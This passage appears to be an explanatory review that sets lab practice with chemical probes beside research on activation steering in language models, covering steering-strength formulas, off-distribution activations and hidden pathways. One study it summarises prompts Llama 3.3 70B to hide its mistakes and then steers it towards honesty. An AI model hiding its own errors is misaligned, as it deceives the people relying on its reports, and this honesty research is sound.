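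Work on MTH1, an enzyme involved in repairing DNA damage, shows both the value and the limits of orthogonal probes. Blagg and Workman recount that several reported MTH1 inhibitors, including TH287, TH588 and S-crizotinib, killed cancer cells, but two newer inhibitors bound MTH1 in cells without killing them. TH287 and S-crizotinib also killed cells that lacked MTH1, and later work traced the toxicity of TH287 and TH588 to tubulin, a protein that cells need to divide. TH287 and S-crizotinib have different structures, so a laboratory that used only those two would have seen the same effect from orthogonal inhibitors and wrongly concluded that inhibiting MTH1 kills cancer cells. Agreement between orthogonal probes is weaker evidence when the effect is cell death, which many off-targets can cause, than when few proteins could produce the effect.

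Blagg and Workman regard a different experiment as the gold standard, in which researchers give cells a mutant version of the target that the probe cannot bind and see whether the probe's effect disappears. If it does, the effect depended on the probe binding the target. The experiment requires knowing which mutation blocks the probe without disabling the protein, and many laboratories will find it easier to add a second compound.

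### How often researchers follow the advice

Sterling and colleagues counted how often published experiments met these recommendations. They chose eight probes that the Portal endorses, screened 1,131 articles and kept 662 research papers that used one on cells. For each paper they recorded the concentration, whether the researchers used an inactive control if one existed, and whether they used another inhibitor of the same target. They left out experiments that need high doses by design, such as those that measure cell survival across a full range of concentrations.

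| Probe | Target | Limit applied | Papers | Used only above limit | No inactive control | No orthogonal inhibitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC1999 | EZH2 | 3 μM | 49 | 35% | 88% | 53% |
| UNC0638 | G9a and GLP | 250 nM | 54 | 70% | 98% | 57% |
| GSK-J4 | KDM6 | 10 μM | 153 | 12% | 89% | none available |
| A-485 | CREBBP and p300 | 1 μM | 30 | 47% | 90% | 60% |
| AMG900 | Aurora kinases | 100 nM | 21 | 14% | none available | 52% |
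| AZD1152 | Aurora kinases | 100 nM | 128 | 31% | none available | 61% |
| AZD2014 | mTOR | 2 μM | 93 | 14% | none available | 40% |
| THZ1 | CDK7 | 1 μM | 134 | 2% | 93% | 69% |
| All eight | | | 662 | 22% | 92% of 420 | 58% of 509 |

Four of the probes had both an inactive control and an orthogonal inhibitor available. Of the 267 papers on those four probes, 11 (4%) used both and kept to the recommended concentration in most of their figures.

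The 22% in the table understates how often researchers exceeded the limit. Sterling and colleagues classed papers that exceeded it in only some experiments as partly compliant and left them out of the 22%. By their counts for the individual probes, 423 papers stayed within the limit throughout, 92 were partly compliant and 147 exceeded it throughout. So 239 papers, or 36%, exceeded the limit at least once. Including the partly compliant papers raises the share for AZD1152 from 31% to 57%.

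The number of compliant papers also depends on which limit is used. Under the SGC's limit of 3 μM, 18 of the 49 papers on UNC1999 complied fully. Under the Portal's limit of 400 nM, only 5 complied, and only in most of their experiments. For GSK-J4, 124 papers stayed within 10 μM, but only 72 stayed within the Portal's limit of 5 μM. Applying the Portal's limits to both probes would reduce the number of fully compliant papers from 423 to about 358.

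UNC0638's low limit does not by itself explain its 70%, even though biologists often work at micromolar doses. AMG900 has an even lower limit, and just 14% of its papers used it solely above that limit. THZ1 has the best record on concentration but is one of the less selective probes in the survey. It bonds to CDK12 and CDK13 about as readily as to CDK7, so a researcher who keeps to 1 μM still cannot attribute an effect to CDK7 alone. Its inactive control also lacks the reactive group, so it would not reveal off-targets that THZ1 bonds to.

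Sterling and colleagues also judged the controls leniently. A paper passed on the inactive control even if it only mentioned the compound and didn't show the data. Any other inhibitor of the target counted as orthogonal, whatever its quality or dose, and many papers used compounds that were chemically similar to the probe or poorly selective.

The survey team also acknowledges that it could have underestimated how often probes are used correctly. Its searches may have missed papers that used them correctly, and some researchers may have had a sound reason for a high concentration. The survey covered so many fields that the team did not feel able to judge each case. The percentages are presented as estimates for eight well-regarded probes and do not cover the many poorer compounds that laboratories still use.

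The survey did not examine target engagement, arguably the most direct check on a dose. In *As research tools improve, our use of them must evolve too* (2023), a post for London's Institute of Cancer Research, Workman writes that Munoz told him compliance on target engagement was also very low. He adds that a paper that falls short of the guidelines is not necessarily wrong, and that he has not always met them himself, for example when the controls he wanted did not exist. He also reports that all 11 papers that met the three recommendations had a chemical biologist as an author, which suggests that a lack of specialist knowledge is part of the problem.

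### The rule of two and guidance since 2023

In response to their findings, Sterling and colleagues propose a "rule of two", under which every study should use at least two compounds at recommended concentrations, either two orthogonal probes or one probe with its inactive control. If a target has both orthogonal probes and an inactive control, they want researchers to use both. They also want journal reviewers to check that the probe was suitable and that the paper shows it engaged or modulated the target in relevant cells at an acceptable dose. The extra work is small, usually a few more wells of cells and one or two more lanes on a gel.

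A study could satisfy the minimum version of the rule with a probe and a control that no longer binds most of the probe's off-targets. Sterling and colleagues recognise this weakness and call a second, orthogonal probe particularly important. That is sensible where one exists, but the Portal listed none for GSK-J4 when they wrote, so its users had only the inactive control.

More probes have become available since then. Sanfelice and colleagues counted 803 on the Portal in late 2024, up from 547 in 2022, but only 332 compounds with a suitable inactive control. They still describe misuse as common, relying on the Sterling survey. The Portal has also begun to mark compounds that make cells accumulate fatty molecules called phospholipids, a side effect that can distort many assays without involving the target. Kolbington reports that the site held more than 1,600 expert assessments by July 2025,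 and that Workman still said experimental biologists were often unaware of both the problem and the advice.

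## How steering strength changes a model's next-token probabilities

The occupancy formula lets a pharmacologist estimate a compound's effect at a given concentration before running the experiment. Steering researchers had little comparable theory for the steering strength α until Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived a formula for the probability of every next token at any α. The formula is exact only for a very simplified language model, but it predicts much of how real ones behave.

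### The simplified model

In the simplified model, a concept is a set of tokens. The vocabulary splits into non-overlapping sets of equal size, such as lowercase letters, capital letters and Greek letters. A context is the text before the token to be predicted, and it contains tokens from only one set. For example, "aab" is a lowercase context, but the next token may come from any set.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues make two main assumptions. The first is that a token's probability depends only on whether the context belongs to the same concept as the token. Under the first, the letter "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG", and equally likely after every lowercase context. The second is that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. This is easy with data this simple. A model they trained had an error of 1.3318, and the theoretical minimum is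 1.3317.

The simplified model gives each context its own vector h, which training can set to any value. A matrix W converts h into one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model leaves out attention and feed-forward layers on the grounds that real language models are flexible enough to fit almost any training data, and starts from the vectors that training would produce.

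Steering adds αv to h, where v is the difference in means between a set P of contexts that belong to the target concept and an equally large set N that do not.

### How steering reweights tokens

Since W is a matrix, the steered logits separate into two parts:

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

The first part gives the model's ordinary logits for the prompt. In the second, Wv is the average of the logits over P minus their average over N. In a perfectly trained model, each logit is the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant shared by all tokens in that context, and the softmax cancels such constants. What steering adds to the logit of a token z is therefore α times the following quantity:

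M(z) = average of log p(z | c) over P − average of log p(z | c) over N

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) the token's log-odds. If M(z) is 2, the token is typically about 7.4 (e²) times as likely in contexts with the concept as in contexts without it. If M(z) is negative, the token is less likely in contexts with the concept. Under the assumptions above, M(z) is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

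Taking exponentials gives the steered probability:

p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

Here p(z) is the token's probability for the current prompt without steering, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)), then rescales the results so they add up to one. A token with a positive M(z) can therefore still lose probability if other tokens have larger multipliers.

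Suppose that a model can continue "Today I feel" with only three tokens, and that a researcher steers it towards joy. The numbers are invented to show how the formula works:

- "glad" has a starting probability of 0.1 and log-odds of 2
- "fine" has a starting probability of 0.2 and log-odds of 1
- "tired" has a starting probability of 0.7 and log-odds of −1

| α | "glad" | "fine" | "tired" | "glad" or "fine" |
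|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.956 | 0.044 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.965 | 0.035 | 0.00004 | 0.99996 |

At α = 1, probability has shifted from "tired" to both joyful words, "glad" and "fine". By α = 2, "tired" has almost no probability left, and the probability that "glad" gains comes mostly from "fine". At α = 4, the model would write "glad" about 96% of the time, even though "fine" also belongs to the concept.

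Small changes in α have large effects because α appears in an exponent. Each extra unit of α multiplies the odds of "glad" against "tired" by e³, or about 20. By comparison, doubling the concentration of a compound only doubles the odds that a binding site is occupied.

### Why most tokens peak and then decline

The formula also gives the rate at which a token's probability changes as α rises:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z)·(M(z) − M̄(α))

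M̄(α) is the average log-odds across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability at steering strength α. As α increases, a token's probability rises while its log-odds are above this average and falls once they are below it. Increasing α also raises the average, because it moves probability towards tokens with higher log-odds. In the example, the average starts at −0.3 and reaches 1, the log-odds of "fine", at α ≈ 0.88, where the probability of "fine" peaks at 0.36.

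Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this happens in general. As α increases, a token with the highest log-odds in the vocabulary always gains probability, and a token with the lowest always loses it. Every other token's probability rises to a single peak and then declines. Tokens outside the target concept always peak before tokens inside it, because their log-odds are lower and the rising average log-odds exceeds them sooner.

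This order of events suggests a range of useful strengths, in which the target concept's tokens have most of the probability but no single token has all of it. In the example, a strength near 1 gives the two joyful words a combined probability of 83%, and the model still uses both. The peaks depend on the starting probabilities, and therefore on the prompt, so no single α is best for every prompt, even in this simple model. If "tired" had started at 0.97 and the other two words had shared the rest in the same proportions, "fine" would have peaked at α ≈ 1.8 instead of 0.88.

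### The S-curve of the target concept

Although individual tokens peak and decline, the target concept's total probability always increases with α. Let F be that total. The logarithm of its odds changes at a rate equal to the difference between two averages:

d/dα log(F / (1 − F)) = (average M inside the concept) − (average M outside it)

The first average is always positive and the second is never above zero, so F always rises. If the difference stayed constant, F would follow a logistic curve, an S-shape that is flat near zero and one and steep in between. The difference varies, but usually not enough to distort this shape. In the example it rises from 2.3 at α = 0 to 3 at very large α, and the last column of the table follows the S-curve closely.

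If all of a non-target concept's tokens have lower log-odds than the rest of the vocabulary, its probability falls as α increases. If the concept includes neither the token with the highest log-odds nor the one with the lowest, its probability approaches zero at both extremes of α. The paper's main text says that such a concept returns to its unsteered probability, but its limit formula gives a change equal to minus the starting probability, which brings the probability to zero. The proof agrees with the formula, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the curve as a bump in slides on the same work.

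The bump means that moderate steering can make an unrelated concept more likely. Suppose a model assigns 5% probability to joyful words with log-odds of 2, 5% to words about food with log-odds of 0, and 90% to gloomy words with log-odds of −1. Steering towards joy raises the probability of the food words to about 7% at α ≈ 0.73, then reduces it towards zero. The food words become more likely at first, even though the vector contains nothing about food, because steering suppresses the gloomy words and part of their probability shifts to the food words.

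An experimenter who only reads samples of the output could easily miss these changes in probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a concept's tokens may become several times more likely and still be too rare to appear in the samples. They suggest that this could explain why off-target concepts seemed to stay constant in earlier results by Park, Choe and Veitch.

### The cost in prediction error

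Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text. For each position in the text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and compute minus its logarithm. The average over all positions is the cross-entropy, and lower is better. For small α, steering increases it by approximately:

ΔCE ≈ ½Vα²

V is the variance of the log-odds among the tokens the unsteered model might produce, averaged over contexts. For the prompt in the three-token example, V is 1.21. The error rises by about 0.006 at α = 0.1 and 0.026 at α = 0.2, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the increase in error. A vector increases the error more if the unsteered model's likely tokens differ widely in their log-odds.

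The formula has no term proportional to α because it assumes that the unsteered model already predicts its training data as well as possible, so a small step in either direction barely increases its error. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily makes overall performance worse. This follows from assuming a perfectly trained model, but a real model predicts imperfectly, so a small push in the right direction could in principle reduce its error on some texts.

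At larger strengths, the simplified model's error stops growing as α² and approaches a straight line that rises without limit, which doesn't happen in real transformers. In the example, the error eventually grows by 2.3 for each unit of α, as the model gives ever smaller probabilities to "tired", which is still the correct word 70% of the time.

### Normalisation and the loss of the prompt

In a real transformer, a researcher who adds αv at a middle layer changes the input to every later layer. The final residual stream is then:

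h + αv + R(α)

Here h is the activation at the steered layer, and R(α) is the sum of the updates from later layers, which depend on α because those layers take the steered stream as input. Each layer normalises its input first, so the updates cannot grow beyond a fixed size, and for large enough α, αv is far larger than h and R(α).

The final normalisation, just before the logits, commonly divides the vector by its length and multiplies by fixed numbers learned in training. This removes the size of αv and keeps only the direction of the total. Suppose that v has length 1 and that everything else in the stream has length 100 and points at right angles to v. At α = 100 the total points halfway between the two. At α = 1,000 it is within 6 degrees of v, and at α = 10,000 within 0.6 degrees. The prompt's contribution is still in the sum, but it hardly affects the direction. As α grows, the logits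 approach:

W·Norm(v)

This limit contains no h, which is why the prompt stops affecting the output at extreme strengths.

Normalisation also explains why the error levels off. Once the model gives the same probabilities after every text, increasing α further doesn't change them, so the average error stays constant. The levelling off therefore doesn't show that the model is compensating for the steering.

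The transformer's limit also differs from the simplified model's in that the most likely token may not belong to the target concept. The transformer's limiting probabilities depend on how v aligns with each token's row of W, whereas the simplified model puts all the probability on the tokens with the highest log-odds, which always belong to the concept.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models from the GPT, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families, with 9 million to 8 billion parameters. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, depression, evil, lying and mathematics. For each concept, they used Gemma 3 12B to generate 500 texts expressing it. For comparison, they used either 500 texts on the opposite concept or 500 that the model under study generated from an empty prompt. They added the difference of means at every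 position in the prompt.

To study individual tokens, the researchers picked the eight that were most likely at a very high strength, usually α = 200, and plotted their probabilities from zero strength upward. Most of the eight probabilities rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout. The pattern held when the researchers used only ten texts per side, steered only the last token of the prompt, or drew new sets of texts. Because they chose tokens that were still likely at very high strength, the plots show little about the rest of the vocabulary, including the many tokens whose probabilities should peak early and then fall to near zero.

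When a middle or late layer was steered, the tokens that became most probable were mostly related to the concept, but many were unrelated when an early layer was steered. The theory also predicts that the tokens with the most extreme log-odds will become most probable. This was generally true at the last layer but not at intermediate layers. The simplified model comes closest to describing the real one at the last layer because no further layers can alter the vector's effect.

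The researchers measured the S-curve on generated text. For each strength, they sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts and had Gemma 3 12B label each completion 1 if the concept was present and 0 if not. The share of 1s mostly followed an S-curve, but in the appendix they describe the prediction as only partly confirmed. Curves for joy were cleaner than curves for lying, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and steering early layers gave erratic results.

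In some of the failures, the most likely next token was a full stop or a dash for certain layers, concepts and ranges of α, and the output degenerated into text that no longer expressed the concept. In a transformer, unlike in the simplified model, a token outside the concept can overtake the concept's best tokens at high strength, and the target concept's probability may then fall as α rises.

The labelling caused another failure. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. They read the completions and found that the first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judging model had wrongly accepted as evil. Most of the early rise disappeared after they rewrote the instructions to include examples of gloomy text that should not count. The original instructions also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no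 sense.

The predictions about error held more consistently. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was lowest near α = 0, curved upwards on both sides and levelled off at large positive and negative strengths. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell as α rose.

### Where the formula stops describing real models

The simplified model predicts that the log-odds between any two tokens change in a straight line as α increases:

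log(p_α(z) / p_α(z′)) = log(p(z) / p(z′)) + α(M(z) − M(z′))

Two other groups have measured how far the straight line extends. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) reached a similar rule in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* by treating steering as a change in how strongly the model believes in a concept before it sees any evidence, and examples in the prompt as the evidence. Both should add to the log-odds. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about whether it would say things that, for example, a psychopath would say, with up to 128 answered examples in the prompt. The probabilities their formula predicted for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones.

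If steering adds a fixed amount to a behaviour's log-odds, the change in its probability depends on how likely the behaviour was before steering. Adding 2 raises a probability of 1% to 7%, or 50% to 88%. A strength that has little effect on one prompt can therefore change many of the answers on another, even though the vector does the same thing inside the model.

The linear relationship held only within a limited range of steering strengths, which varied by personality trait. Beyond that range, Bigelow and colleagues found that the share of answers matching the trait fell to 50%, or chance level, regardless of how many examples the prompt contained. This result would be explained if the model was no longer using the prompt. The matching answer was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so answers that didn't depend on the question would match the trait half the time.

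In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities of whole answers that expressed a concept with those of answers that didn't, using Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. As they increased the steering strength, the log-odds first changed linearly, then the curve bent and finally flattened. Normalisation alone means the curve must eventually flatten, because the logits approach fixed values, but it doesn't determine where the bend begins. Xu and colleagues attribute the bend to activations moving away from those the later layers normally handle.

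Those later layers are the simplified model's most important omission. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) describes steering vectors trained at different layers to reproduce the gains a model had made through reinforcement learning. The researchers normalised each vector and multiplied it by W, which is the same calculation as the limit for very large α. Vectors from layers near the output favoured a few tokens, many of them words that mark a contrast or a second thought. Vectors from lower and middle layers improved the model's performance more, even though they favoured no particular tokens. Their benefit must have come mainly from what later layers did with them, which belongs to R(α). At high strengths, those layers may also respond to the unusual activation itself, in ways that have little to do with the concept.

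The formula also covers only one token at a time. When a model writes a paragraph, each token it generates becomes part of the context for the next, so a small early change can alter everything that follows. A joyful first sentence makes joyful words more likely in the second, even without further steering.

Real contexts usually mix several concepts, and many concepts don't correspond to a set of words. Joy nearly does, because joyful text uses recognisable vocabulary, but a lie can use the same words as a true statement. For example, "I posted the letter yesterday" has the same tokens whether it is true or false. This may be why the curves for lying were among the less regular ones.

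## How a steered activation leaves the model's normal range and why that can mislead

During training, a model's later layers only process activations that text produces. An activation is off-distribution if it is unlike any of those. Steering can easily create one, because it adds the same vector to whatever the residual stream contains, and ordinary text may never produce the resulting combination. Training doesn't guarantee how the later layers will respond to it. They may fail visibly, or they may produce the behaviour the researcher expected through a mechanism the model never uses on ordinary text.

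An activation can be off-distribution even if each of its numbers is normal. Suppose each natural activation is a pair of numbers, and the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that if the natural activations fill a convex shape, swapping numbers between them can always produce points outside it, unless the shape is a box aligned with the axes.

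### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure is L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors:

‖a − b‖ = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)

It is more useful to measure a steered activation's distance to the nearest natural activation, or to one from text that has the intended property, than its distance to its own unsteered version. The distance to the unsteered version grows in proportion to α whether or not the steered activation ends up among natural ones.

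Earth mover's distance compares two whole sets of activations. If each set is a pile of earth, it is the shortest average distance that someone must carry the earth to turn one pile into the other. For two sets of N activations, h and ĥ, it is the smallest average over all ways of pairing them up:

EMD = minimum over pairings of (1/N) Σ ‖hᵢ − ĥ_pair(i)‖

If the natural values are 0, 1 and 2 and the steered values are 1, 2 and 6, the best pairing gives distances of 1, 1 and 4, and the earth mover's distance is their average, 2. The measure responds to changes in the spread of the values as well as in their average. Two samples of natural activations will also be some distance apart, so researchers need that distance as a baseline.

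### Three common interventions

Grant and colleagues measured this distance for three kinds of intervention on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the first, they added a difference-of-means vector that should make the model treat two items in the prompt as if they were switched, and compared the resulting activations with those from prompts where the items were actually switched. In the second, they replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The third was distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a transformation of the activation space to find where a model stores a variable, then swaps the variable's value between two prompts.

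In all three cases, the earth mover's distance between altered and natural activations was larger than the natural baseline. The difference-of-means vector was added at its natural size (α = 1), so a large multiplier did not cause its shift. The autoencoder caused a shift just by reconstructing activations imperfectly, without adding a concept. These interventions can still change the model's answers as intended with high accuracy, so a researcher who checked only the answers would not notice the shift.

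Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are invalid, but they are concerned that some published experiments use much stronger interventions. They cite work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues that multiplied feature values by up to 15, though they did not measure how far those activations moved.

### A circuit that gives the right answer through the wrong unit

To show how an off-distribution activation can mislead, Grant and colleagues built a small circuit with four inputs and three units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

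unit 1 = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The circuit adds up the three units. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Only four activations occur naturally:

| Natural activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
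| B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 3 is silent on all four. The class averages are (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so the difference-of-means vector is:

v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5)

In case 1, adding v to the class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 stay at zero and unit 3 rises to 0.5, so the decision flips to A entirely because of a unit that plays no part in recognising natural members of A. In case 2, adding v gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5). Unit 1 rises to 0.25 and unit 3 stays at zero, so the decision flips because of a unit that also helps recognise natural members of A. The two experiments look equally successful if we examine only the output.

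Grant and colleagues use the vector only at its natural size. Extending their example to other strengths gives these results:

| α | Case 1 score | Of which unit 3 | Case 2 score | Of which unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

In case 2, unit 3, which natural activations never switch on, switches on once α passes 4/3. A researcher who doubled α from 1 to 2 to get a clearer effect would get a score eight times as high, and half of that score of 2.0 would come from unit 3.

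A limit of α = 1 would prevent this in case 2 but not in case 1, where unit 3 switches on at α = 2/3 and no other unit responds until α passes 1. In case 1, no strength flips the decision without unit 3, so a strength below 2/3 keeps unit 3 off but also removes the effect.

The two cases cannot be told apart by their distance from natural activations either. At α = 1, both steered activations are about 0.87 away from the nearest natural one in L2 distance.

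Grant and colleagues also test case 1 by moving the steered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, which is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Unit 3 becomes inactive and the decision returns to B, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural range. But the same test on case 2 leads to the same point and also returns the decision to B, although unit 3 was never active in that case. The midpoint between two natural activations is not itself natural, and this circuit scores it as zero. Checking directly which units are active is more informative, and Grant and colleagues also suggest doing this.

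### Hidden pathways, harmless shifts and dormant changes

Grant and colleagues call unit 3 a hidden pathway, their term for any unit, direction or larger part of a network that is inactive on natural activations in a given context but influences behaviour under an intervention. A hidden pathway can easily mislead by producing the expected answer, which appears to support the hypothesis. The vector v points from class B towards class A, so it raises x₁ and x₂. Unit 3 happens to add those two numbers, and its output counts towards A. If its output had counted against A, the experiment would have failed and the researcher might have looked for the reason.

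Many off-distribution shifts do no harm. In the circuit, adding (2, 0, 5, −3) to an activation changes none of the three units, and so leaves the score the same, because its contributions to each weighted sum cancel out. Yet it moves the activation by about 6.2, roughly seven times the 0.87 in the previous example. Such directions make up the null space of the weights. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any shift that leaves the output of a larger part of the model unchanged across a chosen set of inputs. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a number, its size can become quite unnatural without changing what the model does.

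Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the claim. An engineer who only wants the circuit to output A can use unit 3 as well as unit 1, but a scientist would be wrong to conclude that the circuit normally uses unit 3 to recognise class A. Even a shift in the null-space can undermine a claim about individual weights, because it changes each weight's contribution but not their total.

A shift can also appear harmless in every context a researcher tests and then change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues call these dormant behavioural changes. They add a third class, C, and a number c that represents the context, to the circuit:

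A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + c − 1

The highest score wins, and A wins a tie with B. On natural activations unit 3 is zero, so C can win only if c is above 1.25. After steering in case 1, unit 3 is 0.5, A scores 0.25, and C wins if c is above 0.75. When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, steering towards A therefore produces C, which the unsteered circuit would never produce in that range. Researchers who tested only low values of c would see no failures. They can't test every context in a real model, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any shift outside the null-space and testing the intervention in varied contexts.

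### Keeping interventions close to natural activations

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is to train the intervention to stay near natural activations. It needs a target, which they make by averaging natural activations from inputs that already have the properties the intervention should create. If an intervention should change a stored number from 3 to 5 and leave everything else alone, the target is the average activation on inputs where the number really is 5 and everything else matches. Training then penalises the difference between the altered activation ĥ and this target t:

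penalty = ½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½cos(ĥ, t)

The first term penalises L2 distance, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. A weight sets how much these two terms count relative to producing the right answer.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, adding the penalty to DAS with small penalty weights reduced the earth mover's distance without making the intervention less accurate. Another version of the penalty applies only to the directions holding the variables. On small networks trained to classify artificial data, training DAS on that version alone, instead of on the answers, cut the earth mover's distance along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The resulting interventions also worked better on classes absent from their training. Across 30 training runs, differences in distance accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes.

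The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful shifts, and Grant and colleagues warn that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller. The benefit on new classes has been shown only on simple artificial tasks. The method also works only on interventions with trainable parameters. A difference-of-means vector has none because it is computed by subtraction, so the researcher can adjust only its strength, layer and position.

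Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance is a useful warning sign. Nobody knows which interventions on an ordinary model succeed through a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen added artificial pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They set the pathways' thresholds just above the highest value reached on any test prompt, so the pathways, like unit 3, were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. They then ran 1.4 million interventions, including difference-of-means vectors at strengths up to 5, and switched the pathways off to see which successes depended on them.

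Each warning sign's score is the chance that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on the model and the kind of pathway. These scores fall below 0.5 because activations that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural ones than those that succeeded legitimately. This distance never scored above 0.62 on either task.

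A test of the later layers did better. Liu and Chen forced each later unit to stay within the range it occupies when the model naturally gives the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored at least 0.82 when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their range. When they built the pathway so that every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also compares combinations recovered part of the loss, but not reliably.

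Training can make the problem worse because it rewards any route to the right answer, including one that natural text never activates. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways of the more visible kinds, those pathways supplied more than half of the margin in 81–100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task.

Planted pathways show what can happen, but hidden pathways may be much rarer in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later units outside their natural range. In one experiment on unmodified Qwen 2.5 7B, about 30% did. That experiment used DAS to change whether a verb was singular or plural, but excluded the directions most likely to hold that information. These figures leave out pathways made of unusual combinations of normal values, which the test often misses.

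### Distance and strength in full-size models

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used a system prompt to instruct Llama 3.3 70B to hide its mistakes and steered it towards honesty. They also prompted it to be cold and steered it towards compassion. They scaled each vector so that α = 1 moves an activation by the average gap between the two kinds of response. They then measured how far activations steered at different strengths were from those of honest or compassionate responses, in units of those responses' natural spread.

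The steered activations moved further along the steering direction as α rose from 1 to 5. The best fixed strengths were 4 for honesty and 2 for compassion, so useful steering went well beyond the natural gap, although some of that strength was needed to counteract the system prompt. Two methods that adapt the strength to each token produced much smaller shifts, about a third as large for honesty. Under fixed steering, L2 distance from the unsteered activation necessarily rose with α too. Measuring only along the steering direction can reveal an overshoot, but not an unnatural combination of that direction with the rest of the activation.

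*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, a steered activation has zero probability of exactly matching one that any prompt could produce. Prompts are sequences of whole tokens, so they can reach only separate points in a continuous space, and a shifted activation will almost certainly fall between them. This is as true of a tiny shift as of an enormous one, so the theorem cannot explain why damage grows with steering strength. The paper leaves open how close steered activations come to natural ones.

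Their experiments on three models of about a billion parameters or fewer are more informative. At each position in the prompt, they searched the whole vocabulary for the token whose natural activation was closest to the steered one. The search mostly recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. Steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them closer to those of any other prompt that the search considered.

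Greater strength does not always mean a greater distance from natural activations. If the activations for a concept lie along a curve, a straight push leaves the curve and may meet it again further on. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports steering a model from predicting a bell curve centred on 300 towards one centred on 700. When the centre reached 500, the predicted bell curve was much wider than a natural one, whereas steering along the curved path kept the width about right. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result for questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Straight-line steering produced answer probabilities far from the model's natural ones, while steering along a path fitted to natural activations kept the probabilities close to natural. Halving the strength of a vector that connects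 two natural states can therefore take an activation further from the natural range, by leaving it partway between them.

The evidence that these shifts cause the loss of coherence is partly indirect. Xu and colleagues attributed the bend in their log-odds curves to such shifts, and formulas based on that explanation closely fitted their measurements. The fit makes the explanation plausible, but they used the model's behaviour to infer how far the activations had shifted and did not measure the distance directly.

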